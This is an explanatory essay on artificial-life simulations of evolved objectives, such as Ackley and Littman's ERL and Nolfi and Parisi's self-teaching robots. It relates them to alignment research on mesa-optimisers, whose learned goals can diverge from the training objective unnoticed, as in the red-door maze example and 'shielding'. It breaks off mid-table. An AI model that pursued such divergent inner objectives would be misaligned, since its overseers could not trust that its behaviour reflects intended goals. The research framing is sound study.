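# What small artificial-life simulations can and cannot tell alignment research about evolved objectives

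## What is an evolved objective, and how could a simulation bear on it?

An evolved objective is an internal measure of good and bad that selection has shaped and that guides what an individual learns or chooses. A taste for sweet food is an example. An animal likes some foods more than others and learns over its life how to get the ones it likes, without working out how many descendants a meal will bring. In the early 1990s a few researchers bred populations of simple simulated creatures that inherited a measure of good and bad and learned from it. The best known of these simulations is evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), which David Ackley and Michael Littman described in 1991.

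The programs belong to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes, such as evolution, by building them in software or machines. They also interest alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers produce a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts it until it scores well, and nobody writes by hand any goals it may end up with. Selection is a similar automatic process. If simulated creatures acquire objectives that differ from what selection favoured, trained AI systems might also acquire goals that differ from what their training rewarded, though judging how far a small simulation supports this inference takes some care.

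### An inherited liking for food

A simulation might place a creature, or agent, in a walled space with scattered food. A well-fed agent lives longer and has more offspring. The agent is born liking food but has to learn how to find it during its lifetime.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, built almost exactly this. Their agents are discs with distance sensors at the front and a motor on each side. One item of food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive costs 0.001 units at every time step and movement costs more, so an agent must eat roughly once every 500 to 1,000 steps to keep its energy steady. The chance of dying rises with age and with hunger, and the chance of having a child rises with energy. The child takes 40% of its parent's energy and a copy, with small random changes, of its parent's reward function. A reward function is a rule that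 turns what happens to an agent into a number, where higher is better. Here it has two terms:

reward = F × (items eaten) + 0.01 × M × (force of movement)

F and M are inherited numbers that stay the same for life. A positive F amounts to a liking for food, and a negative M amounts to something like fatigue.

When people talk about "what the creature wants", they mix up four things that are separate in this world. Fitness is the measure by which selection keeps or discards agents, which here is just survival and reproduction. The inherited objective is the pair F and M. The learned policy is the rule, acquired during life, that determines what the agent does given what it senses. The observed behaviour is what a spectator sees. Kanagawa and Doya draw a parallel with neuroscientists' division of the brain's reward system into "liking", which corresponds to the reward function, and "wanting",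 which corresponds to the learned policy.

Any of the four can change while another stays the same. A newborn with a high F has an objective but no useful policy. Two agents, one with a high F and the other with a high M, might both roam widely and eat a lot where food is plentiful, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart until food ran short.

In the actual runs, the evolved rewards did not always match what seemed best for fitness. Because movement uses energy, Kanagawa and Doya expected selection to produce a positive food reward (F) and a negative movement reward (M). Positive food rewards did evolve from random starting values, but the movement rewards split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The positive group surprised the researchers, because an agent that enjoys moving for its own sake can become too active and forage inefficiently.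 Some worlds also had a poor or poisonous food that agents could tell from the normal kind. In those worlds, the reward for the extra food tended to be unstable, while the reward for normal food stayed stable.

Animals, like simulated agents, can have likings that do not track fitness closely. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and others in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new. In their view, evolution probably made exploration pleasurable because, over many generations, it helped animals reproduce. A gap between reward and fitness is therefore not necessarily a defect, since a motive that seems unrelated to fitness in a particular case may still promote it indirectly.

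### Networks, learning and selection

Neural networks control the agents in most of these programs. A neural network is a formula made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to other units. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave entirely differently, so training a network means finding good weights.

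Gradient descent is the usual method today. The programmer defines a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. For each weight the computer calculates the slope, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then applies the rule

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

to all the weights at once. It repeats this many times.

Reinforcement learning suits problems in which nobody can supply the right answer for each situation. The agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to collect more total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, attribute part of the method's success in cognitive science to its generality, because it treats adaptive behaviour as the maximisation of a single number. The theory doesn't specify where that number comes from, which is a programmer's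 choice in engineering and the parent in the food world.

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the basic procedure. The program starts with a random population of "chromosomes", strings of symbols that each encode a candidate solution or an organism, and calculates the fitness of each. Selection then gives the fitter ones more offspring on average. Crossover swaps sections between two parents, and mutation changes a few symbols at random. The cycle repeats with the new population, often for hundreds of generations or more. Unlike gradient descent, the procedure does not require gradients, only some way for better candidates to leave more copies.

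In most engineering uses, the programmer writes a fitness function, while in many artificial-life programs, as Mitchell and Forrest point out, fitness emerges from what happens to an agent over its lifetime. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) gives a reason to prefer emergent fitness, which is that a permanent objective set by the modeller ends up directing behaviour and may suit new conditions badly. But emergent fitness also makes misaligned objectives harder to study, because the researcher has no written function to compare with the agent's reward and has to work out from births and deaths what selection favoured.

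When selection acts on agents that also learn, one adaptive process runs inside another. The outer loop slowly selects or adjusts the learners, and the inner loop is the learning each agent does during its lifetime.

### Why artificial life joined evolution to learning

Artificial-life researchers had a general reason to build such nested systems. According to Bedau, the field's working hypothesis is that simple computer models can capture the essential nature of processes such as self-organisation, adaptation and evolution. Christopher Langton, who helped found the field, described its subject even more broadly as "life as it could be". Learning and evolution are both forms of adaptation, so anyone hoping to understand adaptation in general would want to see how they affect each other.

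In *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, Belew (1990) noted growing interest in combining neural-network learning with evolutionary algorithms and started from a short 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Hinton and Nowlan wanted to test the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that was first learned comes to be inherited because learners survive long enough for genes that produce it to appear. In their model, as Mitchell and Forrest describe it, each individual has 20 connections. Its genes fix each connection as present or absent, or leave it open to learning. Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> settings (about a million) is correct, and the rest are worthless. An individual gets 1,000 tries at guessing its open connections, and the sooner it succeeds, the higher its fitness.

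Guessing helps because it lets selection favor individuals whose genes are only partly correct. An individual with ten connections correctly fixed and ten open has one chance in 1,024 of success on each try, and so about a 62% chance of succeeding within its lifetime. Without learning, its ten correct genes would give it no advantage. In the experiments, individuals with every connection correctly fixed evolved only when learning was included.

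The model has no evolved objective, however. The individual recognises the right answer because the programmers built the test of success into the program. A creature in a more lifelike world has no such test, and *Learning and evolution* explains the difficulty in terms of information. Selection provides one number per life, the count of offspring, which arrives too late for the individual to learn from. The senses provide information all the time, but it bears only very indirectly on how well the individual is doing. Evolution might bridge this gap by giving the agent a way to turn sensory information into its own reinforcement signals. An inherited liking for food is one such signal. Over many past generations, eaters left more descendants, and the liking lets a learner benefit from that fact at the moment of eating.

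### Objectives inside trained networks

Alignment researchers describe a similar structure in machine learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it was one. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches for ways to reach some objective, that network is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"). The network's objective is one that worked well enough in training, and it may differ from the training objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making these two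 objectives match, while outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. In every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. An observer could tell which one the agent had learned to pursue only in a maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere. For this reason, they distinguish the objective that a mesa-optimiser uses from its behavioural objective, the one that its behaviour appears to serve.

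The food world has a counterpart for each of these. Fitness corresponds to the training objective, F and M correspond to the mesa-optimiser's objective, and an observer who only watches the agents corresponds to someone who watches the maze. But in the food world the observer can also look inside the agents. M is a single number with a known meaning, and its sign shows whether the agent likes to move. ERL is comparable on a slightly larger scale, because a separate network, with weights fixed from birth, scores how good each situation is. In a large trained network, nobody knows in advance which weights, if any, encode an objective. The old simulations appeal to alignment researchers in large part because an observer can check a guess about an inner objective against the objective itself.

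Kanagawa and Doya gave their agents a learning algorithm and a reward function with two values left for evolution to set. Hubinger and colleagues worry in part about optimisation that arises without anyone planning it, and a program with the learner built in cannot show whether that would happen. It can show what an outer loop does to an objective once there is a place for one. Even then, we can see that M is positive without knowing why selection made it so. Bullock, in *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, draws on the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's observation that it is far easier to build a system with interesting behaviour than to find out why it behaves that way, and automatic design widens the gap.

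### Four kinds of claim

A result has external validity to the degree that it holds in a system other than the one in which researchers found it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that establishing external validity takes "an argument of some substance" for laboratory experiments as well as simulations. Artificial-life researchers have never agreed on how strong their own claim to it is. Bullock describes views ranging from treating software creatures almost as another kingdom of living things, which a digital naturalist could study, to treating simulations as aids to reasoning, like equations and thought experiments. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* similarly contrasts simulations as thought experiments with simulations as realistic copies of their subject.

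Much of the dispute is easier to handle once we specify which claim a simulation is meant to support. There are at least four such claims, and they need different evidence.

A possibility claim is a claim that something can happen, and one run is enough to establish it for the program itself. Selection for survival and reproduction left some of Kanagawa and Doya's agents with a strong liking for costly movement, so such selection does not always produce a dislike of wasted effort. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, defend abstract models in evolutionary biology on these grounds, as tests of whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions that people attach to it in words. Possibility in some other system is harder to establish. Philosophers often hold that a credible toy model supports a claim about what is possible in the world, but Sjölin Wirling, in *Is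 credibility a guide to possibility?*, argues that nobody has yet shown why credibility should be enough.

Testing a mechanism claim, a claim about how something happens, requires changing one condition and observing the result. When Kanagawa and Doya supplied too much food, rewards stopped evolving. When they made food scarcer or moved it periodically, the rewards for movement became smaller. This suggests that a reward for movement persists where waste does little harm, although testing rival explanations would require separate runs.

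A frequency claim is about how often something happens. Counting runs gives a rate, but only for one program with one set of choices, such as the energy in an item of food or the size of mutations. Kanagawa and Doya drew their mutations from a distribution that allows occasional large jumps, and a different distribution might have given different proportions of agents with positive and negative M. Servedio and colleagues insist that only empirical work can establish which assumptions nature commonly meets.

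The transfer claim, that the same thing will happen in a particular other system, is the most demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that detailed quantitative predictions about a target may call for stricter standards than general, qualitative conclusions about a class of systems. A transfer claim about the food world would need evidence that whatever raised M under mutation and reproduction also acts when gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, and that nothing in training cancels it.

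## What did Ackley and Littman's 1991 simulation show?

ERL implemented the idea that evolution can supply the signals an individual learns from. Ackley presented it at an artificial-life conference in February 1990, and Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990) summarised the talk. Ackley and Littman's full account, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992), appeared in the conference proceedings, which later papers date to either 1991 or 1992.

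### The world and the agents

The agents live on a grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. The original paper reported few of its settings and came with no code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose many values themselves when they rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their grid has 100 by 100 cells. Plants sprout at random where there is room. A carnivore chases any agent it can see, wanders at random otherwise, and feeds on corpses. An agent can climb an empty tree, where carnivores cannot see it, but it has to climb down before it can go anywhere else.

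Every agent has energy and health, and it dies when either reaches zero. Moving uses energy, and eating a plant or a corpse restores it. Collisions and attacks by carnivores reduce health. With the 2026 settings, a full store of energy lasts for about 330 moves, and ten attacks kill a healthy agent.

Agents reproduce without being scored from outside. Mitchell and Forrest explain that an agent with enough energy can reproduce by copying its genome with some mutations, and that two nearby agents can also produce offspring by crossover.

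According to the talk's abstract, which Yaeger quotes, each simulation stopped at one million steps. Successful individuals could live for 25,000 steps or more, and a population that established itself could go through 300 generations or more before the limit. That is at most about 3,300 steps per generation, so the longest-lived agents lived several times as long as the usual interval between a parent's birth and its child's.

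Each agent's brain consists of two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent senses and outputs a single score for how good the situation is. The genome fixes this network's weights for life. The action network takes in the same information and outputs two bits, which pick one of the four neighbouring cells to move to. The genome sets only this network's starting weights, which learning then changes. Offspring inherit the starting weights, so an agent cannot pass on what it has learned.

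In the 2026 version, each network has 28 inputs. Of these, 24 describe the surroundings, with one input for each kind of cell (empty, wall, plant, tree, carnivore, agent) in each of the four directions. Each of these inputs is 1 when that kind of cell is next to the agent, falls evenly to 0.5 at a distance of four cells, and is 0 beyond that. The other four inputs are health, energy, whether the agent is in a tree, and a constant 1. Both networks have a single layer, so the evaluation network has 28 weights and the action network has 56, and an agent inherits only these 84 numbers.

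The evolved objective in ERL is the list of 28 evaluation weights, which a researcher can read directly. A positive weight on "plant to the east" means the agent's score rises as it gets closer to a plant in that direction. A general liking for plants requires four positive weights, one per direction, and each of them has to evolve.

### One time step

At each step the agent scores its current situation and compares the result with the score from the step before. The difference is the reinforcement:

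r = E(x<sub>t</sub>) − E(x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is everything the agent senses at time t, and E is the evaluation network's output. If r is positive, the last move made things better by the agent's inherited standard. The program uses r to adjust the action network, which then chooses the next move.

The difficulty is that r shows whether the last move was good without showing which move would have been best. Ackley and Littman dealt with this by a method called complementary reinforcement back-propagation, the subject of their paper *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning*. A short reference page, *CRBP*, sets out the rule. Each output of the action network is a number between 0 and 1, which gives the probability that the corresponding bit will be 1. After a good result, the program trains the network towards the bits that it actually produced. After a bad result,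 it trains the network towards the opposite bits. If s is an output and o is the bit drawn from it, the errors to correct are

after success: o − s

after failure: (1 − o) − s

Back-propagation, the standard way to calculate slopes for gradient descent in a network, then changes the weights to reduce these errors.

A gentler rule for failures would reverse the sign of the success error, giving s − o. This rule and the complementary rule push an output in the same direction, but by different amounts. If an output of 0.95 produced a 1 and the move turned out badly, the gentler rule would give an error of −0.05, which hardly corrects the mistake, while the complementary rule would give −0.95. The complementary rule is a gamble, however, because a bad move leaves three others untested and the rule favours the one whose bits are both different.

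The following example uses invented numbers. An agent senses only three things: the nearness of a plant to the east, the nearness of a carnivore to the north, and its own energy on a scale from 0 to 1. Its evaluation weights are +0.6 for the plant, −0.9 for the carnivore and +0.4 for energy. The plant is three cells away, which gives a signal of 0.67. There is no carnivore in view, and energy is 0.50. The score is

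E = 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60

The action network's outputs are 0.40 and 0.70. If the bits 0 and 1 mean "go east", the chance of going east is 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%. Suppose the agent goes east. The plant is now two cells away (signal 0.83) and energy has fallen to 0.49, so the new score is about 0.70 and r is about +0.10. The move counts as a success, so the targets are 0 and 1, and the errors are −0.40 and +0.30. One update with a step size of 1 raises the chance of going east in the earlier situation from 42% to about 44%.

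Suppose the same move also brings a carnivore into view, four cells to the north. Its signal of 0.5 takes 0.45 off the score, r becomes about −0.35, and the target switches to 1 and 0, which means "go west". After one update the chance of going east is about 39%, and the chance of going west rises from 12% to 14%. The carnivore might have appeared whichever way the agent went, but the agent still becomes a little less likely to walk towards a plant. Over many steps such accidents should mostly cancel out.

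Ackley and Littman also had the agent repeat each learning update. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, after a success, the program repeats the update until a new sample from the network gives the same move, up to 20 times. After a failure, it repeats the update until a new sample gives a different move. A successful move that the network was unlikely to produce therefore gets more updates than one it was already likely to produce.

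Because the reinforcement is a change in score, a simple liking for food can teach an agent to avoid eating. When the agent in the example steps onto the plant and eats it, the plant's signal drops from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 0.6. If the meal fills the energy store, that adds only 0.4 × 0.51, or about 0.20. Eating therefore counts as a failure, and the agent learns to avoid the last step of its approach. The weight on energy would have to be about 1.2 or more for the meal to count as a success. Evolution has to balance the weights against each other, and the sign of one weight isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn.

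Other features of the evaluation network have no effect. The constant input adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Multiplying all the evaluation weights by ten also makes no difference, because the learning rule uses only the sign of r. Selection cannot act on these differences, so the genes behind them can vary freely.

### Evolution and learning, together and apart

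Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population. The table lists what the agents in each of them had to work with.

| Population | Starting action weights | Evaluation weights | Learning during life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning (ERL) | Shaped by selection | Shaped by selection | Yes |
| Evolution alone | Shaped by selection | No effect | No |
| Learning alone | Not shaped by selection | Not shaped by selection | Yes |
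| Fixed networks | Random | No effect | No |
| Random walk | None | None | No |

Ackley and Littman measured success roughly by how long a population lasted before dying out, averaged over many separate runs. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations with both evolution and learning (ERL) lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone did far worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo summarise the same results more strongly, saying that ERL populations significantly outlived the others, but they note that the original paper gave no variances, confidence intervals or statistical tests. The wide gap between ERL and evolution alone is probably real even so, but the narrow gap between ERL and learning alone could be partly due to chance.

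That narrow gap matters for the study of evolved objectives because the learning-only agents didn't have any. In the 2026 version, these agents learn during life, but each starts with evaluation weights that no ancestor's success has influenced and keeps them until it dies. Those weights may happen to favor plants or walls, so although the agent learns by the same rule as an ERL agent, what it learns to pursue is arbitrary. If such populations last almost as long as ERL populations, the survival figures give little support to the idea that good inherited goals were the main reason for ERL's success.

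Learning towards arbitrary goals could help a population in at least two ways. First, it may stop agents from getting stuck. An agent with a fixed network may walk into the same wall until it dies, while an agent that learns has some chance of scoring its situation as getting worse, as its health and energy fall, and trying the opposite direction. Second, even when nothing is inherited, agents that happen to like food and dislike carnivores live longer, so they make up a larger share of the population than of the newborns. Either effect could keep a population going without any improvement from one generation to the next.

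Average extinction time may also hide some of the value of evolved goals. An ERL population starts with random genomes, so its goals are initially no better than those of a learning-only population. The two can differ only after several generations of selection. If many populations died out early, their extinction times would be little evidence of what evolution can do with an evaluation network, and would bring the two averages closer together. Comparing only populations that survived, say, the first 100,000 steps would be more informative.

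Any advantage ERL had can't be attributed to the evolved goals alone, because ERL agents inherited both evolved evaluation weights, which set their goals, and evolved action weights, which set their starting behaviour. Learning-only agents inherited neither. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could take agents from a late ERL population, replace their evaluation weights with random ones, keep their starting action weights, and measure how much sooner they die. Randomizing the starting action weights and keeping the evaluation weights would show how much the evolved goals help an agent born without useful habits. None of the five populations in the original comparison has either combination.

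The poor performance of evolution alone is easier to interpret. Without learning, an agent has only the behaviour it was born with, and in a random starting population that behaviour is nearly always bad. Selection needs survivors, and learning can keep some agents alive long enough to provide them. Learning played a similar role in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where partly correct individuals could guess the rest, but agents in ERL also have to inherit a way to judge success.

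Extinction time also measures how long a population lasts, while selection in this world acts mostly on individuals. An agent that eats every plant it finds may have many offspring but leave no plants nearby for them. A population of excellent foragers could in principle die out sooner than a population of mediocre ones, so the ranking doesn't directly measure how well individual agents behaved.

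### Which genes stayed constant

Besides measuring survival, Ackley and Littman examined the genes in the ERL populations connected with approaching food. Some of these genes set how the evaluation network scores nearby food, and others set the action network's starting tendency to move towards it.

Mitchell and Forrest report that in earlier generations of a run, the evaluation genes for food were fairly constant across the population, while the action genes varied more. In later generations, the action genes were the more constant of the two.

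Mutation keeps introducing changes into every gene, so if a gene stays much the same across a population, the likely reason is that agents with altered copies leave fewer descendants. A standard result in population genetics is that, for a gene in a simple cloned genome, the share of the population carrying a harmful version settles at about u/s, where u is the chance per birth that mutation damages the gene and s is the fraction by which the damage reduces an agent's offspring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that u is 0.001. If a broken liking for food reduces an agent's offspring by 10%, about 1% of the population will carry one. If the reduction falls to 0.5%, the share rises to about 20%. Variation can therefore spread in a gene that is still useful but matters less than it did.

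Ackley and Littman interpreted the reversal as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first, each agent has to learn to approach food, and it can do so only if its evaluation network scores food as good. Once most agents approach food from birth, they depend less on the inherited liking for it. Selection then preserves the action genes but acts more weakly on the evaluation genes.

This explanation fits the pattern well, but other processes can also make genes constant. If a population descends from a few recent ancestors, its members will share many genes, useful or not. A useless gene can also spread because it sits in the same genome as a very useful one, particularly when agents reproduce by copying themselves. Comparing two groups of genes in the same population removes part of this problem, since both groups have the same ancestry. Another check would be to compare both groups with genes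 that have no effect, such as the one for the constant input to the evaluation network. If selection had stopped protecting the evaluation genes for food altogether, they should vary about as much as that one.

Mitchell and Forrest also cautioned that nobody had completely analysed the effect or determined how strong it was. Ackley and Littman measured a change in which of the genes varied. The claim that inherited behaviour had taken over a job from learning is an inference from this change, although a plausible one. A direct test would be to switch learning off in agents from different points in the same run. If the Baldwin interpretation is right, early agents should become much worse at finding food and late agents only slightly worse.

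### Shielding

The Baldwin effect explains how good behaviour can come to be inherited, but not what happens afterwards to the goals that made the behaviour possible. Ackley and Littman used the term shielding for cases in which one inherited component protects another from selection, allowing the protected one to deteriorate. A good action network can shield a bad evaluation network. Because agents behave well from birth, selection does little to remove those with poor goals, and mutations in the goals build up through drift.

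It may seem strange that an agent could survive while learning from a bad goal. Suppose an agent is born with a strong tendency to run from carnivores, but a mutation makes it score carnivores as good. Each time it escapes, the carnivore's signal gets weaker, the score falls, and the escape counts as a failure. Learning therefore works against the tendency to run every time running saves the agent's life.

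The effect on selection depends on how fast the damage happens. Suppose the agent starts with a 95% chance of fleeing, and each escape lowers the log-odds of fleeing by 0.1. After about 30 escapes, the chance would fall to 50%. If the agent meets a carnivore once every 500 steps, that would take 15,000 steps, or more than four generations at the pace given in the talk's abstract. Most of its offspring would already have been born. An agent that lived for 25,000 steps would eventually be harmed by its bad goal, but only after passing it on to its descendants. With faster learning or more carnivores, the harm would come before reproduction and selection would remove the mutation. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the original paper did not specify its learning rates, so we cannot calculate from it how strong the shield should have been.

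A goal can also be useful at one age and harmful at another. As a hypothetical example, an agent in a tree is safe from carnivores but has to leave to find food. If its evaluation network gives a high score to being in a tree, climbing up counts as a success and climbing down as a failure. A young agent with little experience might climb only when a carnivore is close. After thousands of steps of learning, the same agent could become so reluctant to leave that it starves. Its genome hasn't changed, but its behaviour has moved from what its action genes encoded towards what its evaluation genes reward.

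Shielding differs from an ordinary failure to learn because the bad goal doesn't show in the agent's behaviour at birth, and more learning makes the agent worse. An observer who watched only young agents, or who judged the population by how well it was surviving, would conclude that its inherited goals were sound. Reading the evaluation weights would reveal the problem earlier, as would letting the agents live and learn for much longer than usual.

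Shielding would also be easy to miss in runs that stop at one million steps. Mutations need many generations to build up, so a population could still be healthy when the run ended, even though its goals were already deteriorating.

If such a population later died out, its history alone would not show why. Decayed goals could cause extinction if they shortened enough lives or left the agents unable to relearn when conditions changed. But a population on a small grid can also die out because of a shortage of plants, a run of bad luck with carnivores, or a chance fall in numbers from which it does not recover. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter could save the simulation at a late stage and restart it many times from that point, keeping the evaluation weights in half of the restarts and replacing them with weights from an earlier generation in the other half. If shielding had put the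 population in danger, the populations with the earlier weights should last longer.

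## What did other simulations of the 1990s add?

An ERL agent inherits a goal and a starting behaviour and then learns, so it is hard to tell how much each of these contributes to its success. Other researchers of the period let evolution control different parts of the agent. Much of their work built on Hinton and Nowlan's model from *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

### From a spike to a slope

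Only one setting of the model's 20 connections raises fitness, so without learning, a graph of fitness would be flat with a single spike. Selection would have no differences in fitness to act on until an individual happened to have that setting.

With learning, an individual with k open connections and all its others correct succeeds on each random try with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − (1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>)<sup>1000</sup>.

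| Open connections (all others correct) | Chance of success on each try | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | Over 99.9% |

Among individuals with no wrong genes, each additional correct gene now raises fitness, so the spike has become the top of a slope. An individual with even one wrong gene gets no such benefit, because it can never find the answer by guessing. Learning also helps a good set of genes to spread. Without it, an individual that happened to be born with the correct setting would usually fail to pass it on after mating with a different one, and Hinton and Nowlan calculated that it would have fewer than one correct child on average.

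Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection for fixing the last few connections, because an individual with two open connections needs only about four tries to find the right settings. Fixing both would save it about three tries out of 1,000. Inherited behaviour replaces learned behaviour only to the extent that learning is slow or reduces fitness.

The objective lies in the programmers' test of success. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged in a footnote that an organism must be able to recognise success before learning can guide evolution. They added that some traits now inherited may once have been behavioural goals of an organism's ancestors. Ackley and Littman later interpreted the genes for approaching food in a similar way.

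Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used simulated evolution to design a neural network's learning rule. A 35-bit genome encoded a formula for changing the network's weights, and selection favoured formulas that worked on a range of small classification tasks. Starting from populations that could not learn, evolution produced several good rules. One was the well-known delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the gap between the network's output and a target. But Chalmers supplied the targets, so the networks did not evolve their own objectives for learning.

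### Networks that teach themselves

Nolfi and Parisi had evolution supply the targets for learning. They began in 1993 with foragers in a grid world and later used small wheeled robots, which Nolfi and Floreano describe in *Learning and evolution*. A robot's network has four inputs from its distance sensors and four outputs. Two outputs drive the wheels, and the other two, called teaching outputs, serve as targets for the wheel outputs. At each step the delta rule adjusts the weights behind the wheel outputs to bring those outputs closer to the teaching outputs. The genome sets all the starting weights, but the weights behind the teaching outputs stay fixed for the robot's life.

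The evolved objective is therefore in a teaching signal. ERL's evaluation network scores how good a situation is, and the agent must discover which moves improve the score. A teaching output instead specifies a wheel speed for each situation, and the only error that learning corrects is the difference between that speed and the actual one.

The robots had to find an invisible target in a small arena as quickly as possible. The arena had either bright walls, which the sensors detected from 6 cm away, or dark walls, which they detected from only 1 cm. A good search therefore required different reactions to the same sensor reading, and a newborn robot had no direct information about which arena it was in.

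After learning, these robots outperformed robots from populations that evolved without learning, but at birth they performed worse. Nolfi and Parisi then altered parts of the evolved robots:

- With random starting weights for the wheels and the evolved teaching weights intact, robots performed badly all their lives, even though their wheel outputs moved closer to the targets.
- With random teaching weights and the evolved wheel weights intact, learning destroyed whatever ability the robots had at birth.
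- When the teaching outputs drove the wheels directly, performance fell significantly.

So the evolved targets did not match the best actions. Nolfi and Parisi (1994), in *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses*, had already found that the best target for producing a desired output was usually different from that output. They argued that when a network controls a moving agent, a target both pulls the output towards itself and, by changing the agent's behaviour, changes what the agent will sense and learn from next. Evolved targets seemed to be a compromise between these two effects.

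Lifespan could be another reason for the mismatch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wheel output starts at 0.4, the best value is 0.6, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the output and its target. After four updates, a target of 0.6 brings the output only to about 0.47, while a target of 1.0 brings it to about 0.61. If the agent's life ends soon afterwards, the exaggerated target is better. After 20 updates, however, the exaggerated target overshoots, bringing the output to about 0.93.

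Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag found a failure of this general kind in *Robustness in the long run*. They rebuilt the robot experiment, selected robots over lives of 10 trials, and then let the best ones continue for 1,000 trials. On average these robots hit the walls in about 400 of the trials, and the lowest count was 142. Godzik and colleagues pointed out that nothing a robot did after the tenth trial had affected selection. The design of the network makes the result less surprising, because the wheel outputs and the teaching outputs have the same inputs and layout. With enough learning, a robot will therefore come to act just as its teaching outputs specify, and Nolfi and Parisi had shown that robots perform worse when they do that. Unlike shielding, in which goals decay over generations, this failure needs no new mutations and can happen within one life.

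Learning slowly toward a target is sometimes useful. Robinson and Bullinaria, in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, simulated foragers that had to bury food in summer to survive a winter without any. When the agents could sense the season and their own energy, self-teaching gave them no advantage over networks with fixed weights. When they could sense only where food was, fixed networks ate everything they found and survived for about 410 days. Self-teaching agents survived for about 450 because they were born burying food and their teaching signal acted as a timer, later switching them to eating it.

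Whether self-teaching helps depends on the task. Robinson and Bullinaria cite a 1993 study by Williams and Bounds in which simple fixed networks did better than self-teaching ones on a task like the original grid-world foraging task. *An Examination of Hypotheses Regarding Learning and Evolution* (Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters, 2008), a student replication of the robot experiment, found no significant benefit from learning in either arena, although it used a different simulated robot, altered sensor ranges and smaller populations.

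### Selected to eat, trained to predict

In all these studies the learning signal had some connection with the task that selection rewarded. *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, 1994) used separate tasks for learning and selection. Its creatures lived in a grid world and sensed the distance and direction of the nearest food. At each step the network chose a move and predicted what the creature would sense after making it. Back-propagation then reduced the error between the prediction and the actual reading. Selection depended only on food eaten, not on prediction accuracy. The best 20 of 100 creatures each left five copies, with a few weights changed at random.

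Learning did not adjust the weights that led directly to the move outputs. But prediction and movement used the same seven hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs), so learning to predict also changed how a creature moved.

Populations that learned to predict ate more on average than populations that did not learn, though their best individuals ate no more. After the first few generations, creatures also became better at finding food during their lives. Later generations learned to predict better than the first generation had, though they did not predict better at birth.

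The only error measured inside such a creature is prediction error, and the researchers chose that measure. Nothing inside the creature rates food as good. Finding food is an objective only in the researchers' count of the food it finds and in an observer's description of how it improves.

Nolfi, Elman and Parisi explained the benefit by what they called dynamic correlation. Two creatures may forage equally well at birth, but the weight changes that improve prediction may happen to improve foraging in the first and worsen it in the second. The first will then eat more over its life and leave more offspring. Selection therefore favours starting weights from which learning to predict also improves foraging.

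Inman Harvey offered a simpler explanation, that learning undoes some of the damage from mutation. Most creatures in these populations are mutated copies of a few good foragers. Suppose that foraging gets worse with distance from one ideal set of weights, that mutation moves a creature a distance m away from it in a random direction, and that learning then moves the creature a fraction δ of the way towards the best weights for prediction. If D is the distance between the two ideal sets, the average squared distance from the foraging ideal becomes

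(1 − δ)²m² + δ²D²

With m = 1, D = 3 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.90, compared with 1 before learning. But an unmutated creature moves slightly away from the ideal. Learning almost any second task could therefore help the average creature without helping the best one. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, Stone (2007) later proved a related effect in linear networks, where relearning part of a skill can restore the rest.

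Carse and Oreland tested both explanations in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*. They rebuilt the simulation and reproduced the main result. They then took the best creature from each of 20 runs with learning and 20 without, and measured how much food each creature and its mutated copies ate with prediction learning switched on or off.

| Creatures tested | Food eaten, learning off | Food eaten, learning on |
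|---|---|---|
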